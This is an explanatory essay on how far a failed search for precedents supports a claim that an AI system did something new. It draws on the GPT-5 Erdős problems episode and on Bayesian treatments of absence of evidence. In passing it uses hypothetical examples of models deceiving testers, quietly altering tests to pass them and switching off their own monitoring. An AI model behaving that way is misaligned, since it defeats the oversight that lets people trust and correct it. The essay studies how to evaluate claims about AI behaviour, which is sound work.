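# When failing to find a precedent shows that an AI system did something new

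## What it means to say an AI system did something without precedent

Researchers, companies and journalists often report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done something without precedent, such as proving a theorem that nobody had proved or deceiving its testers in a way that nobody had seen. They usually say this because somebody looked for an earlier case and found none. That can be good evidence that the act was new, but sometimes it mostly reflects where the person looked.

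In October 2025 a public claim of this kind turned out to be wrong, and the posts are still available. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems in papers and letters. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023, at first for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. His website marks each problem as open or solved. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing it one evening when he came across problem 339, which seemed too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which returned a reference to a published solution, as he recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*.

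The wording then changed from post to post, as the quotations in eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) show. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, the company's language model, had "solved" problem 339 (the quotation marks are Bubeck's) by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, who had extended the search with Sawhney, wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

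Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". As Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, GPT-5 had found papers Bloom did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. The word "found" also misled readers, who took "found a solution" to mean that the model had devised one, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in *Erdosgate*.

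A month later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), with Weil among the co-authors, published a corrected tally in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten more, and had helped to correct a misprint in another. It had also produced a new idea for problem 848, which was not among the famous ten. That idea, together with suggestions from commenters on Bloom's site, was enough to settle the problem.

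### From "none found" to "the model originated it"

According to Bubeck and colleagues, calling a problem "open" on a list such as Erdős Problems means, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Bloom gives a similar warning on the site's own pages: "There may be literature on this problem that I am unaware of". The label therefore records a search for precedents that found none. A precedent is an earlier case that matches the behaviour at the level of detail at which someone claims novelty.

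Weil's claim that GPT-5 had made a discovery depends on two inferences. The first is from "no precedent was found" to "no precedent exists", and the second is from "no precedent exists" to "the model originated the result". They fail for different reasons, and evidence for one may not support the other.

How strongly an empty search supports "none exists" depends on its coverage, which is the probability that it would have found a precedent if one existed. It also depends on the starting odds, which are how likely a precedent was before anyone looked. Bloom's list was a poor basis on both counts. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that has been cited about 700 times, and any of the citing papers might have contained the answer. Sawhney had seen problems that looked too approachable before, and had usually found a solution after enough searching. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems on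 the site that moved from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, some of them because a reader found a proof that was already years old. A seeded item is a known earlier case that a searcher uses to test a method. Problem 339 served as one by accident, because a solution was in print and ordinary searching had missed it.

Experts who have never heard of a result have also done a kind of empty search, but nobody has measured how much it covered. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how many parity checks (simple consistency conditions) an error-correcting code needs to avoid certain patterns, one for each group of two or more points among *n*. A standard random construction needs about *n* checks. After several faulty arguments, GPT-5 proved that at least *n*/2 are necessary, and Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction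 that needs no more than that, rounding down. By their own account in Bubeck and colleagues, they were very excited, but then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. This is an example of a deflation, the later discovery that a behaviour reported as new had a precedent or a more ordinary explanation.

A model may not have originated a behavior even if no precedent for it ever turns up. In January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, which are language models that software lets act over many steps without a person directing each one. Agents there appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. Even if no AI agents had done so before, people could still have written the posts, because the site's design let anyone with an access key post under any agent's name.

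*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to look for signs of human prompting. An agent running without prompts posts on a schedule, every four hours or more, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced, and human prompting makes the spacing less regular. Of 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human prompting. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent may also post irregularly when its hosting fails, and Li's check on promotional wording found no significant link with the timing classes. Still, crediting the agents requires ruling out their operators as the source, which a search for earlier machine religions cannot do.

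An AI system can also reach a result that already exists without having copied it. This is called independent rediscovery, and it is hard to establish. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) checked a Google DeepMind system's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied four solutions later found in the literature. They found none, but could not rule out that the system had absorbed the solutions in training. A different proof is better evidence of independence. For Erdős problem 281, an AI system produced a proof distinct from the older published one.

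### What goes into a model's output

Whether a model could have copied something depends on how developers make it and how people run it. A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from web pages, books, scientific papers and code. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the numbers come to encode grammar, facts, ways of arguing and, for some passages, the exact words.

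A model does not encode a reliable list of sources, so it can produce Alon's proof without attributing it to him. This is how Guruswami and Gopalan came to think the proof was new.

After this stage, developers usually train the model further on example conversations, and then on its own attempts at tasks, strengthening whatever led to attempts that human raters or automatic checkers scored well. All of this material, including text that other models wrote, counts as training data when assessing a claim of novelty. Outsiders cannot access much of it. If it includes test items or their equivalents, which is called contamination, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. These equivalents include semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item but different wording, so a search for exact strings will miss them.

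A model cannot have learned in training what nobody had written by its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, publishes cutoffs alongside a set of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, 17 of which have since been solved. The latest published cutoff among the models it had tested by the end of October was June, before any of the solutions, so the models with published cutoffs could not have learned a published solution in training. The prompt (the text that a user supplies) may still have contained part of the answer, and a model with web search could have read a newly published paper.

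What a model produces also depends on chance. When a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, can lead to different answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 reached the *n*/2 bound on some attempts at the coding question and only a weaker one on others. The prompt matters as much. GPT-5 Pro, a version that spends longer on each question, wrongly answered that an equation from black hole physics had no symmetries worth mentioning when it was asked about that equation straight away. It found them all when it was given a simpler equation first.

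A model shows a behaviour at some rate under some prompts, rather than simply having or lacking it. If that rate is one in a thousand, a tester who draws a hundred samples will miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten, and may then report it as new when it appears in the next model.

### Fixing the claim before the search

Both inferences require the claimant to say first what is supposed to be new, and compared with what. This means choosing a level of description (how finely to specify the behaviour), a comparison record (the earlier cases against which the behaviour is supposed to be new), and a rule for what counts as a match.

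Patent offices have had to make these choices explicit because money depends on them. In Europe, the comparison record is everything made available to the public before the filing date, whether in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way, according to the European Patent Office's *Article 54*. Language, place and age make no difference, as a rule, according to the office's *State of the art*. In American practice, a match requires a single earlier source that contains every element of the claim, though not necessarily in the same words, according to the official text reproduced by BlueIron IP, an intellectual property firm. The level of description also matters. The European Patent Office's *Generic disclosure and specific examples* explains that a specific precedent rules out a more general claim, but a general precedent usually does not rule out a specific one. For example, if someone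 has already disclosed a thing made of copper, nobody can claim the same thing made of "metal" as new, but they can still claim it in some other metal.

No such statute defines the record for claims about AI, so people use different ones. The record may be the published literature, the model's training data, or a list of known incidents. For an emergent ability, one that researchers report as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, it is the behaviour of the smaller models. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, the mathematician Will Sawin used human ideas as the record. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as saying that, "as far as we can tell", humans had not come up with this idea, though they could have.

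The matching rule is the choice people most often leave unstated, and it mattered in the October search. For part of problem 750, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper that proves something slightly different, about splitting a network into two sides. Taking the larger side gives the result Erdős asked for, and the model added that easy last step itself. The result was not in the literature if a precedent must state it, but it was if a competent reader only has to be able to get there in a line. Most mathematicians would probably say it was.

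One small result from the same collection shows how much turns on all this. Gradient descent is a method for finding the minimum of a function *f* by taking repeated steps downhill:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − *η*∇*f*(*x*ₙ)

Here *η* is the step size and ∇*f* the slope. For a convex (bowl-shaped) function whose slope changes at a rate of at most *L*, a recent paper examined which step sizes guarantee that the successive values *f*(*x*ₙ) trace a convex curve, so that each drop is no larger than the one before. The paper's first version proved that every step size up to 1/*L* guarantees this and that none above 1.75/*L* does. Its second version extended the guarantee to every step size up to 1.75/*L*. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 17 minutes, it had a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/*L*.

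Is that new? Taking the paper's two versions as the whole record, and counting a stronger theorem as a match for a weaker one, the answers come out like this:

| What GPT-5 Pro did, from coarse to fine | Record: first version only | Record: both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Proved that some range of step sizes gives a convex curve | Old | Old |
| Proved that every step size up to 1.5/*L* does | New | Old |
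| Proved this by its own particular chain of inequalities | New | New |

The bottom row holds because the model's proof is quite different from the one in the second version, and closer in spirit to the first. This difference is also some evidence that the model didn't copy the result. Bubeck had picked a paper too recent for the training data and checked the reasoning logs for web searches, so GPT-5 Pro very probably derived the 1.5/*L* bound itself. The result was still old against the fuller record, because a better bound was already public.

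The table could continue with more detailed descriptions. Described token by token, the proof is almost certainly without precedent, but so is nearly every page anyone writes. A claimant who can refine the description after seeing the search results can always reach a level of detail at which nothing matches, which is a good reason to write the description down before the search starts.

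## What a failed search is worth as evidence

Suppose a claimant has fixed the claim in this way, searched, and found nothing. We can calculate the probability that a precedent exists anyway from the starting odds and the search's coverage, simply by counting.

Suppose 700 out of 1,000 behaviours that people might report as new do have a precedent. Searches with a coverage of 0.9 find precedents for 630 of the 700 and miss them for the other 70. They also find none for the 300 behaviours that really are new. So 370 searches find no precedent, but one exists in 70 of those cases, or 19%.

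In general, let *p* be the probability before the search that a precedent exists, and let *d* be the coverage. A search can come back empty because a precedent exists and the searcher missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or because none exists, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that a precedent exists, given an empty search, is therefore

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

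This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If *p* is 0.7, a failed search with a coverage of 0.5 lowers the probability that a precedent exists to 0.54, so the behaviour is still more likely to be old than new. A coverage of 0.9 lowers it to 0.19, and getting below 0.05 takes a coverage of about 0.98.

| Probability of a precedent before the search | After an empty search with coverage 0.5 | After an empty search with coverage 0.9 | Coverage needed to get below 0.05 |
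|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.995 |

The requirement climbs so steeply because an empty search multiplies the odds of a precedent, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1 − *d*, the share of precedents the search misses. Raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.98 cuts that share from 10% to 2%, and once a search has come back empty, any precedent that exists must be one it missed.

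Searchers can also mistake a near match for a precedent. Accepting the 1982 paper on Erdős problem 750 would be such a mistake if a precedent must state the result itself. Let *f* be the probability that a searcher who has found no true precedent accepts a false one. If *f* is the same whether or not a true precedent exists, the probability of an empty search is multiplied by 1 − *f* in both cases. That factor cancels out of the formula, so an empty search is as strong evidence as before. If false matches happen only when no precedent exists, perhaps because the searcher keeps looking and grows less strict, an empty search is slightly weaker evidence. An *f* of 0.2 in that case alone would raise the 0.19 to 0.23.

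The more serious problem is that the searcher wrongly rejects some new behaviours. With a coverage of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.2, no precedent exists in about 9% of the cases where the searcher reports one if the starting probability is 0.7, and in 66% if it is 0.1. A reported precedent is easy to check because the searcher can show it to other people, who can apply the matching rule themselves. After an empty search, they have nothing comparable to check.

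### Absence of evidence

An empty search with any coverage at all makes a precedent less likely. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) proves more generally that if an observation is more likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then looking for it and failing to see it must count against the hypothesis, at least a little. Taken literally, the popular statisticians' slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence conflicts with this result and with the rule above.

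Finding no precedent is evidence only if someone has looked where a precedent would show up. A person who never checks the snow around a cabin learns nothing about bears from having seen no tracks. Checking doesn't help either if a friend in the cabin covers up bear tracks, because the snow would look the same whether or not a bear had come. Similarly, searching a company's announcements for an AI behaviour that the company would rather not announce has close to zero coverage, however carefully the searcher reads.

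Stephens's proof gives the direction of the evidence but not its size. In 2009, the philosopher Elliott Sober had offered a way to measure the size using the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. An empty search has probability 1 if no precedent exists and 1 − *d* if one does, so the ratio is 1/(1 − *d*). That is 2 when the coverage *d* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.98. The ratio does not depend on the starting odds. Dividing the starting odds that a precedent exists by this ratio gives the updated odds, which is the updating rule again.

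Sober's main example is an expedition that looks for a fossil intermediate between two living species, to test whether they share an ancestor. If they do, and evolution is gradual, an intermediate creature must have existed. If they don't, suppose there is a one in two chance that it existed. Suppose also that the expedition has a one in a hundred chance of finding a fossil of the creature if it existed. The probability of a find is then 0.01 with common ancestry and 0.005 without it, so a find doubles the odds of common ancestry. The probability of finding nothing is 0.99 with common ancestry and 0.995 without it, so an empty dig lowers those odds by only half a percent. The expedition's small chance of success cancels out of the ratio between the two probabilities of a find, but it makes finding nothing likely with or without common ancestry, which is why an empty dig is such weak evidence.

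On this account the slogan is an exaggeration of the claim that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, proposed a reading that keeps more of the slogan, on which an empty search is evidence of absence but not objective evidence, meaning evidence whose weight scientists can agree on. Everyone accepts that if the intermediate creature never existed, the expedition will find no fossil of it. But the probability of finding none if the creature did exist depends on its environment, habits, predators and much else, and scientists assign different probabilities to these. They will therefore agree that the empty dig counts against the creature's existence but disagree about how much. Strevens considers it worthless to agree only that the dig counts against the creature, because that doesn't settle whether the creature probably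 never existed or the diggers haven't looked hard enough.

A find, by contrast, shows that the creature existed, however likely or unlikely the find was. Strevens exempts only one kind of empty search, one that has explored the whole space. Strevens offers all this as an interpretation of the T-shirt, without defending it, and calls the resulting doctrine "rather extreme".

When nobody has measured the coverage of the search behind an AI claim, Strevens seems to merely describe what happens. Suppose two readers agree that there is a 70% chance a precedent exists before the search. One thinks the search would have caught 95% of precedents, and ends up with a 10% chance that one exists. The other thinks it would have caught 30%, and ends up with 62%. The empty search moved both readers towards novelty, but they still disagree about whether the behaviour is probably new, and calling the search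 "extensive" won't resolve that disagreement.

The disagreement need not last, however. Although paleontologists can't test how much of a known set of creatures the fossil record preserves over millions of years, a searcher can measure a method's coverage by counting how many seeded items it finds. That measurement gives Sober's ratio a number that other people can check.

Before then, a claimant can still work out the result for the lowest coverage a sceptical reader would grant. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* similarly recommends using the strongest and weakest probabilities one can reasonably defend in church history. Sometimes the range doesn't matter. If the two readers had started from a probability of 0.1 that a precedent existed, they would have ended up with 0.6% and 7%, and would have largely agreed. So an unmeasured search can be good enough, but only when a precedent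 was unlikely to begin with.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Often a claim of novelty rests only on an expert never having heard of such a thing. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg named this reasoning in the title of a book chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg places on it. The person must rely on a source, the source must cover the subject reliably, and enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The source must also have carried no report, and the person must have been in a position to notice one.

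Claims about AI often fail the condition about time. In the first week after a model's release, several people may have seen the same behaviour but not yet written it up, so failing to find a report is very weak evidence that the behaviour is new. Guruswami and Gopalan had a different problem. Alon's proof had been public for years, but they hadn't heard of it.

In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had attracted little coverage. The same reasoning works for the Eiffel Tower, which is almost certainly still standing if nobody has mentioned its collapse. An earlier AI proof of a famous conjecture would also have been widely reported, so failing to find one is good evidence that there wasn't one. Failing to find an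 earlier model that quietly altered a test to pass it is weaker evidence, because such a case might have been recorded only in a bug tracker.

People don't seem to be bad at this sort of inference. In two experiments reported in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), participants judged whether something missing from the data was a coincidence or part of a pattern. The researchers varied how strongly participants should have expected it to be missing, and the judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model. If that carries over to claims of novelty, mistakes probably come less from poor reasoning than from the search coverage people assume when nobody has given them a figure.

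Historians call the same inference the argument from silence. In *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), quoted at length in Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024), Garraghan requires first that the writer who does not mention an event would certainly have known about it, and second that the writer would then certainly have mentioned it. He gives examples of how easily the first condition fails. Around 405, Saint Augustine, who was well read in church controversy, did not know about the Synod of Sardica, a major church council held some sixty years earlier. Yet he knew of a rival council held nearby at the same time, and of works by two authors who mention Sardica often.

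Garraghan also warns that earlier writers had their own ideas of what was worth recording. The same warning applies to AI, over a much shorter period. Testers of an older model may well have seen a behaviour that now looks alarming, taken it for a glitch and not recorded it.

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) restates the conditions that John Lange set out for documents in 1966. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. Few records of AI behaviour come close to meeting the second condition. Bloom's site does not meet it for solutions to Erdős problems, as Bloom's warning makes clear.

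Duncan doubts that anyone can put numbers on such arguments and thinks they persuade largely through the authority of the person making them. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Holmes infers from a dog that didn't bark that the dog knew the horse thief. Nobody in the story asks whether the dog was asleep, or had been drugged like the stable boy, because the person drawing the inference is Holmes. People accept an expert's word that a result is new in much the same way, which is a good reason to measure the search's coverage.

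The philosopher Timothy McGrew quantified the argument in a model that Milstead explains. Coverage is roughly the product of three probabilities: that a witness noticed the event, that the witness recorded it, and that the record survived and is known to present-day historians. If each is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is 0.30, and silence raises that probability only to just under 60%.

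A claim that no AI system has ever behaved in a certain way depends on a similar chain. For a search to turn up an earlier case, somebody must have noticed the behaviour, thought it worth writing down and made the account public, and the searcher must find and recognize that account. If each of these four steps has a probability of 0.9, the coverage is only 0.66, and a failed search lowers a starting probability of 0.7 that a precedent exists only to 0.45. The narrower claim "No published report describes this behaviour" depends only on the last step, because it is false only if such a report exists. With the same 0.9 for that step, a failed search lowers a starting probability of 0.7 that there is a report to 0.19.

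Relying on somebody else's summary adds steps to the argument. Milstead's main example is Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic who argued that Papias, an early second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian, does not report Papias mentioning them. The argument needs six steps to hold: Papias would have noticed the gospels' standing, recorded it and left a record that lasted, and Eusebius would then have done the same. Anyone who calls an AI result new because a survey article cites no earlier case is making a similar argument.

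### Choosing the new ones from many

Laboratories and journalists rarely examine only one behaviour. Suppose that a team screens 100 behaviours of a new model, 90 of which have precedents, and that its searches have a coverage of 0.9. The team finds precedents for 81 of the 90 and misses the other 9. It also finds nothing for the 10 behaviours that are new. It therefore reports 19 behaviours as new, although 9 of them have precedents.

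The team's method has a coverage of 0.9, which means that it finds an existing precedent nine times out of ten. When the team has found no precedent, the chance that none exists is only 53% in this case. Readers may confuse the two figures and think that nine out of ten of the reported novelties are real.

Screening many behaviours does not in itself make any one of them more likely to be old. The 47% error rate is the same as in the last row of the table above, which concerns a single behaviour. Publishing only the 19 can mislead readers because it leaves out the 81 behaviours with known precedents, which were the evidence that precedents are common. A reader who sees only the 19 might guess a starting probability of about one half, apply the rule correctly and calculate an error rate of 9%. If the team also reports that it screened 100 behaviours and found precedents for 81, the reader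 can divide 81 by the coverage of 0.9 to work out that 90 were old.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argues that a scientific finding is less likely to be true when researchers test many relationships with little preselection, when few of the candidates in a field are real, and when definitions are flexible. Financial interest and a larger number of teams studying the same question also make a finding less likely to be true. Most of this applies to claims of novelty too, but the source of error differs somewhat. Chance alone can produce a false finding in a statistical test, and repeating the test will usually expose it. A search tends to miss precedents for a reason that persists, such as an old paper being in another language or using an unfamiliar name for the same thing, so repeating the same search will miss them again.

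A second search in different places can help a lot. If it also has a coverage of 0.9, and its misses are independent of the original search's, it will find precedents for about 8 of the 9 behaviours wrongly reported as new. That leaves about 11 reported behaviours, of which roughly 8% are wrong. Similarly, the number of Erdős problems for which AI systems were thought to have found novel solutions shrank as people kept checking.

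People also screen results on social media, but nobody counts the candidates. Many people try things on a new model, post the strangest result they get, and see whether anyone replies with an earlier example. The posts that spread as "never seen before" are the ones that drew no such reply. Without knowing whether they came from a hundred candidates or a million, a reader cannot work back to the starting odds, as they can with the team's 100.

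### Where starting odds can come from

The starting odds have to come from somewhere other than the search. The best source would be a record of how often things that people were ready to call new had a precedent. Medicine comes closer than most fields to having such a record, because medical researchers regularly pool the results of earlier trials of a treatment in a meta-analysis. A meta-analysis shows in retrospect which earlier trials addressed the same question as a given trial.

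Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, studied 1,523 randomized trials included in 227 meta-analyses from 2004. For each trial, they measured the share it cited of the trials in the same meta-analysis that preceded it by more than a year. The median share was 21%. Of the 1,101 trials with five or more predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many there were to cite.

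Karen Robinson also looked at whether the reports claimed to be first, as Science News' *Citation amnesia* describes. She read the 15 reports that cited the largest share of their predecessors and the 15 that cited the smallest. One of the best-citing reports claimed to be the first trial of its kind, and so did four of the worst-citing ones. None of the five was first. (With numbers this small, the difference between one and four could easily be chance.)

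Five of the 30 trial reports were presented as the first on their question, although at least three earlier trials had addressed each question. The sample can't show how often claims to be first are false, because the study included only trials with that many predecessors, so any such claim in it was bound to be false. It therefore can't support starting from a very high *p*.

Estimating how often such claims are false requires a sample that includes real first trials. In *Randomised trial reports continue to be islands of evidence*, Clarke and Hopewell (2013) looked at all 35 trial reports in the May 2012 issues of five leading medical journals, whether or not the trials had predecessors. Five introductions said that the trial was the first, but Clarke and Hopewell don't report how many of those claims were true. The two studies can't be combined to estimate the rate either. If one in six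 trials with predecessors falsely claims to be first, as in Robinson's subsample, then 35 trials with predecessors would produce about six false claims, which is more than the five claims, true or false, in the journals. Robinson's subsample of thirty reports from the two extremes of a ranking is too small and too unusual to give a base rate.

Whether a medical trial has a precedent also depends on what counts as a match. Robinson told Medical Xpress (2011) that researchers often consider their work so "unique" that no earlier study is relevant, even when someone else has included it in a meta-analysis with similar research. Some of them may be right, because a trial can be the first in children or at a certain dose even if a meta-analyst reasonably groups it with trials in adults or at other doses. Robinson also suspects self-interest, since journals look for novelty and leaving out earlier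 studies makes a result look more like a breakthrough. People who announce AI results have much the same incentive.

A serious objection to reading any of these figures as measures of searching is that researchers can find a study and still not cite it. Robinson and Goodman acknowledge that they could not tell why authors left trials out, and that the authors may have considered those trials when planning their own. When they presented the work at a conference, a scientist in the audience said that tight page limits had forced him to choose between explaining new data and citing related work in full.

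Page limits are probably only part of the explanation. Researchers write a trial's protocol, or plan, before they have any results to explain, yet only 41% of the protocols examined in *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* cited a review or trial that had informed the design. The 21% also describes an older practice. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, a study of 4,003 trials, found that the share citing an earlier systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% from 2020 on. Researchers may now search better or cite more of what they find, and the figures can't separate the two.

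Citation figures give a minimum for coverage, assuming authors have found whatever they cite. A single precedent is enough to defeat a claim of novelty, so the relevant figure is the share of trials that cited at least one predecessor, not the 21%. Among trials with five or more predecessors, that share was 77%, so coverage in that group was at least 0.77 and may have been much higher. This also shows that coverage depends on how many precedents there are. A single earlier case in an obscure place is much easier to miss than fifty earlier cases, so a search method can do well on common behaviours and badly on rare ones.

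The incentives and the looseness about what counts as the same thing carry over from medicine to AI, but the numbers probably don't. Medical trials have fairly standard names for treatments and conditions, and meta-analysts go back and assemble the earlier cases. People who describe AI behaviour often make up their own words for it, and for most kinds of behaviour nobody has assembled the earlier cases, which should make precedents harder to find. On the other hand, the same language models that produce the claims are good at finding papers under unfamiliar wording, as GPT-5 did for Bloom's list. The medical evidence is therefore a reason to be suspicious of claims to be first, even from competent people, but it doesn't provide a value of *p* to use in the formula for a language model.

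Where there is no good record of similar claims, a claimant can estimate the probability that a precedent exists from the number of chances there were for one to arise. If earlier systems showed a behaviour at a rate *r* on each of *n* separate occasions, the probability that it happened at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in a million, this is 63% for a million conversations and above 99.99% for ten million. Earlier systems may have been unable to do the thing at all, in which case *r* is zero, and that is often the point in dispute. But for an odd remark or a small deception that a widely used chatbot might produce now and then, a starting probability above 0.9 that an earlier system has done it seems reasonable, and a failed search of the published record can do little to lower it. A behaviour that requires a tool released last month has had few chances to occur. If the starting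 probability of a precedent is as low as 0.1, a failed search that would have caught slightly more than half of all precedents is enough to bring it below 0.05.

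## Estimating how much of the record a search covered

An empty search gives no basis for measuring its coverage. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that the same is true of a search that returns many results. Suppose someone reads only what a search returns, and two possible collections differ only in the documents it leaves out. In one, none of those documents is relevant, and in the other, all of them are. The reader can't tell the two collections apart, however carefully they read the results, so a limit on what the search missed can hold for both only if it allows for every remaining document being relevant.

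Occasionally a complete record exists, and anyone can use it to check whether an empty search missed something. In November 2026, volunteers were pruning an enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis by deleting definitions and lemmas that no other file seemed to use. An AI system had written most of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) built an index from the compiled files, which record what each item depends on. The index listed 454,574 items that no other file used, but 96.5% of them were used inside their own file. One author had deleted eight items after a text search that did include the same file. The search had missed a name because it came after a dot, so the deletion broke the build, and a second change restored six of the eight items.

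There is no compiled index of precedents for AI behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure how well their search finds other cases, then assume it would have done about as well at finding the precedent they were looking for, if one exists.

### Testing the search on known cases

The most direct way to estimate coverage is to test the search on known precedents of similar behaviours. Someone who wants to claim that no earlier model had switched off its own monitoring could collect 20 documented cases of models tampering with their test environments in other ways, and count how many the same search method finds.

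Suppose it turns up all 20. If the coverage is *d*, and the search finds or misses each item independently, the probability of this is *d*²⁰. A low coverage would make such a clean result unlikely. The lowest coverage that still gives it a 5% chance satisfies *d*²⁰ = 0.05, so

*d* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If the search finds all 20 items, the searcher can say with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least about 0.86. For *n* items, all found, the share the search misses is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the same confidence level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so this bound is about 1 − e^(−3/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 items it gives 0.15, close to the exact 0.14.

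The 0.86 is a cautious figure. The search may well be much better than that, but 20 items are too few to show it. With a probability of 0.7 that a precedent existed before the search, a coverage of 0.86 leaves a probability of about 0.25 that one exists. If the search misses just one of the 20, the lower limit drops to 0.78. Getting the probability of a precedent below 0.05 can take many more seeded items:

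| Probability of a precedent before the search | Coverage needed to get below 0.05 | Seeded items needed, if the search finds them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 149 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 598 |

Few kinds of AI behaviour have 149 documented cases, let alone 598. In practice, seeded items can support a claim of novelty when a precedent was unlikely or about as likely as not. They can also reveal a poor search, however likely a precedent was.

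All this assumes that the seeded items are as hard to find as the unknown precedent. They are probably easier, because somebody has already found them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that relevant items collected by reviewing a search's own results represent what that search can find, not relevant items in general. In the extreme case, a search tested on seeds from its own earlier results will find all of them again, however poor it is.

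A milder version is harder to notice. Suppose half of all precedents are in well-indexed papers, where the search finds 98% of them, and half are in forum posts and appendices, where it finds 30%. The search's coverage is then 0.64. But if all 20 seeds come from the well-indexed papers, the search will find all of them about two times in three, and the searcher will then report a coverage of at least 0.86.

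Takamatsu and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. On a random sample of the Lean files, a simple text matcher found 97% of the uses within the same file but only 16% of the uses in other files, so testing it only on same-file uses would have made it look excellent.

The best seeds are therefore cases that were found by some means other than searching, or that ordinary searches had missed. Erdős problem 339 was a good seed for this reason. Software engineers have used a similar method to test how well inspectors find defects in documents. In two experiments described by Takamatsu and colleagues, researchers put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document. These were defects that people had made while writing the document or had detected in later phases of development.

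A random sample of relevant items would be better still, but collecting one takes a lot of reading. In the systematic reviews of research that Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues examined in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (2026), 5% of records were relevant on average, and finding 15 relevant ones by reading at random would take about 300 records on average and up to 1,800. Precedents for one particular AI behaviour are bound to be a much smaller share of any large collection.

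Searchers can also make the seeds harder to find. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test in which a fixed procedure, such as a paraphrasing program, produces variants of each known item, and the tester counts how many the search misses. The share of items with at least one missed variant can be much higher than the average share of variants missed, so testers should say which share they are reporting. If a search finds 20 reports as written but misses a third of them after rewording, its success depended on wording that the unknown precedent may not share. However, the test covers only the kinds of rewording the procedure generates.

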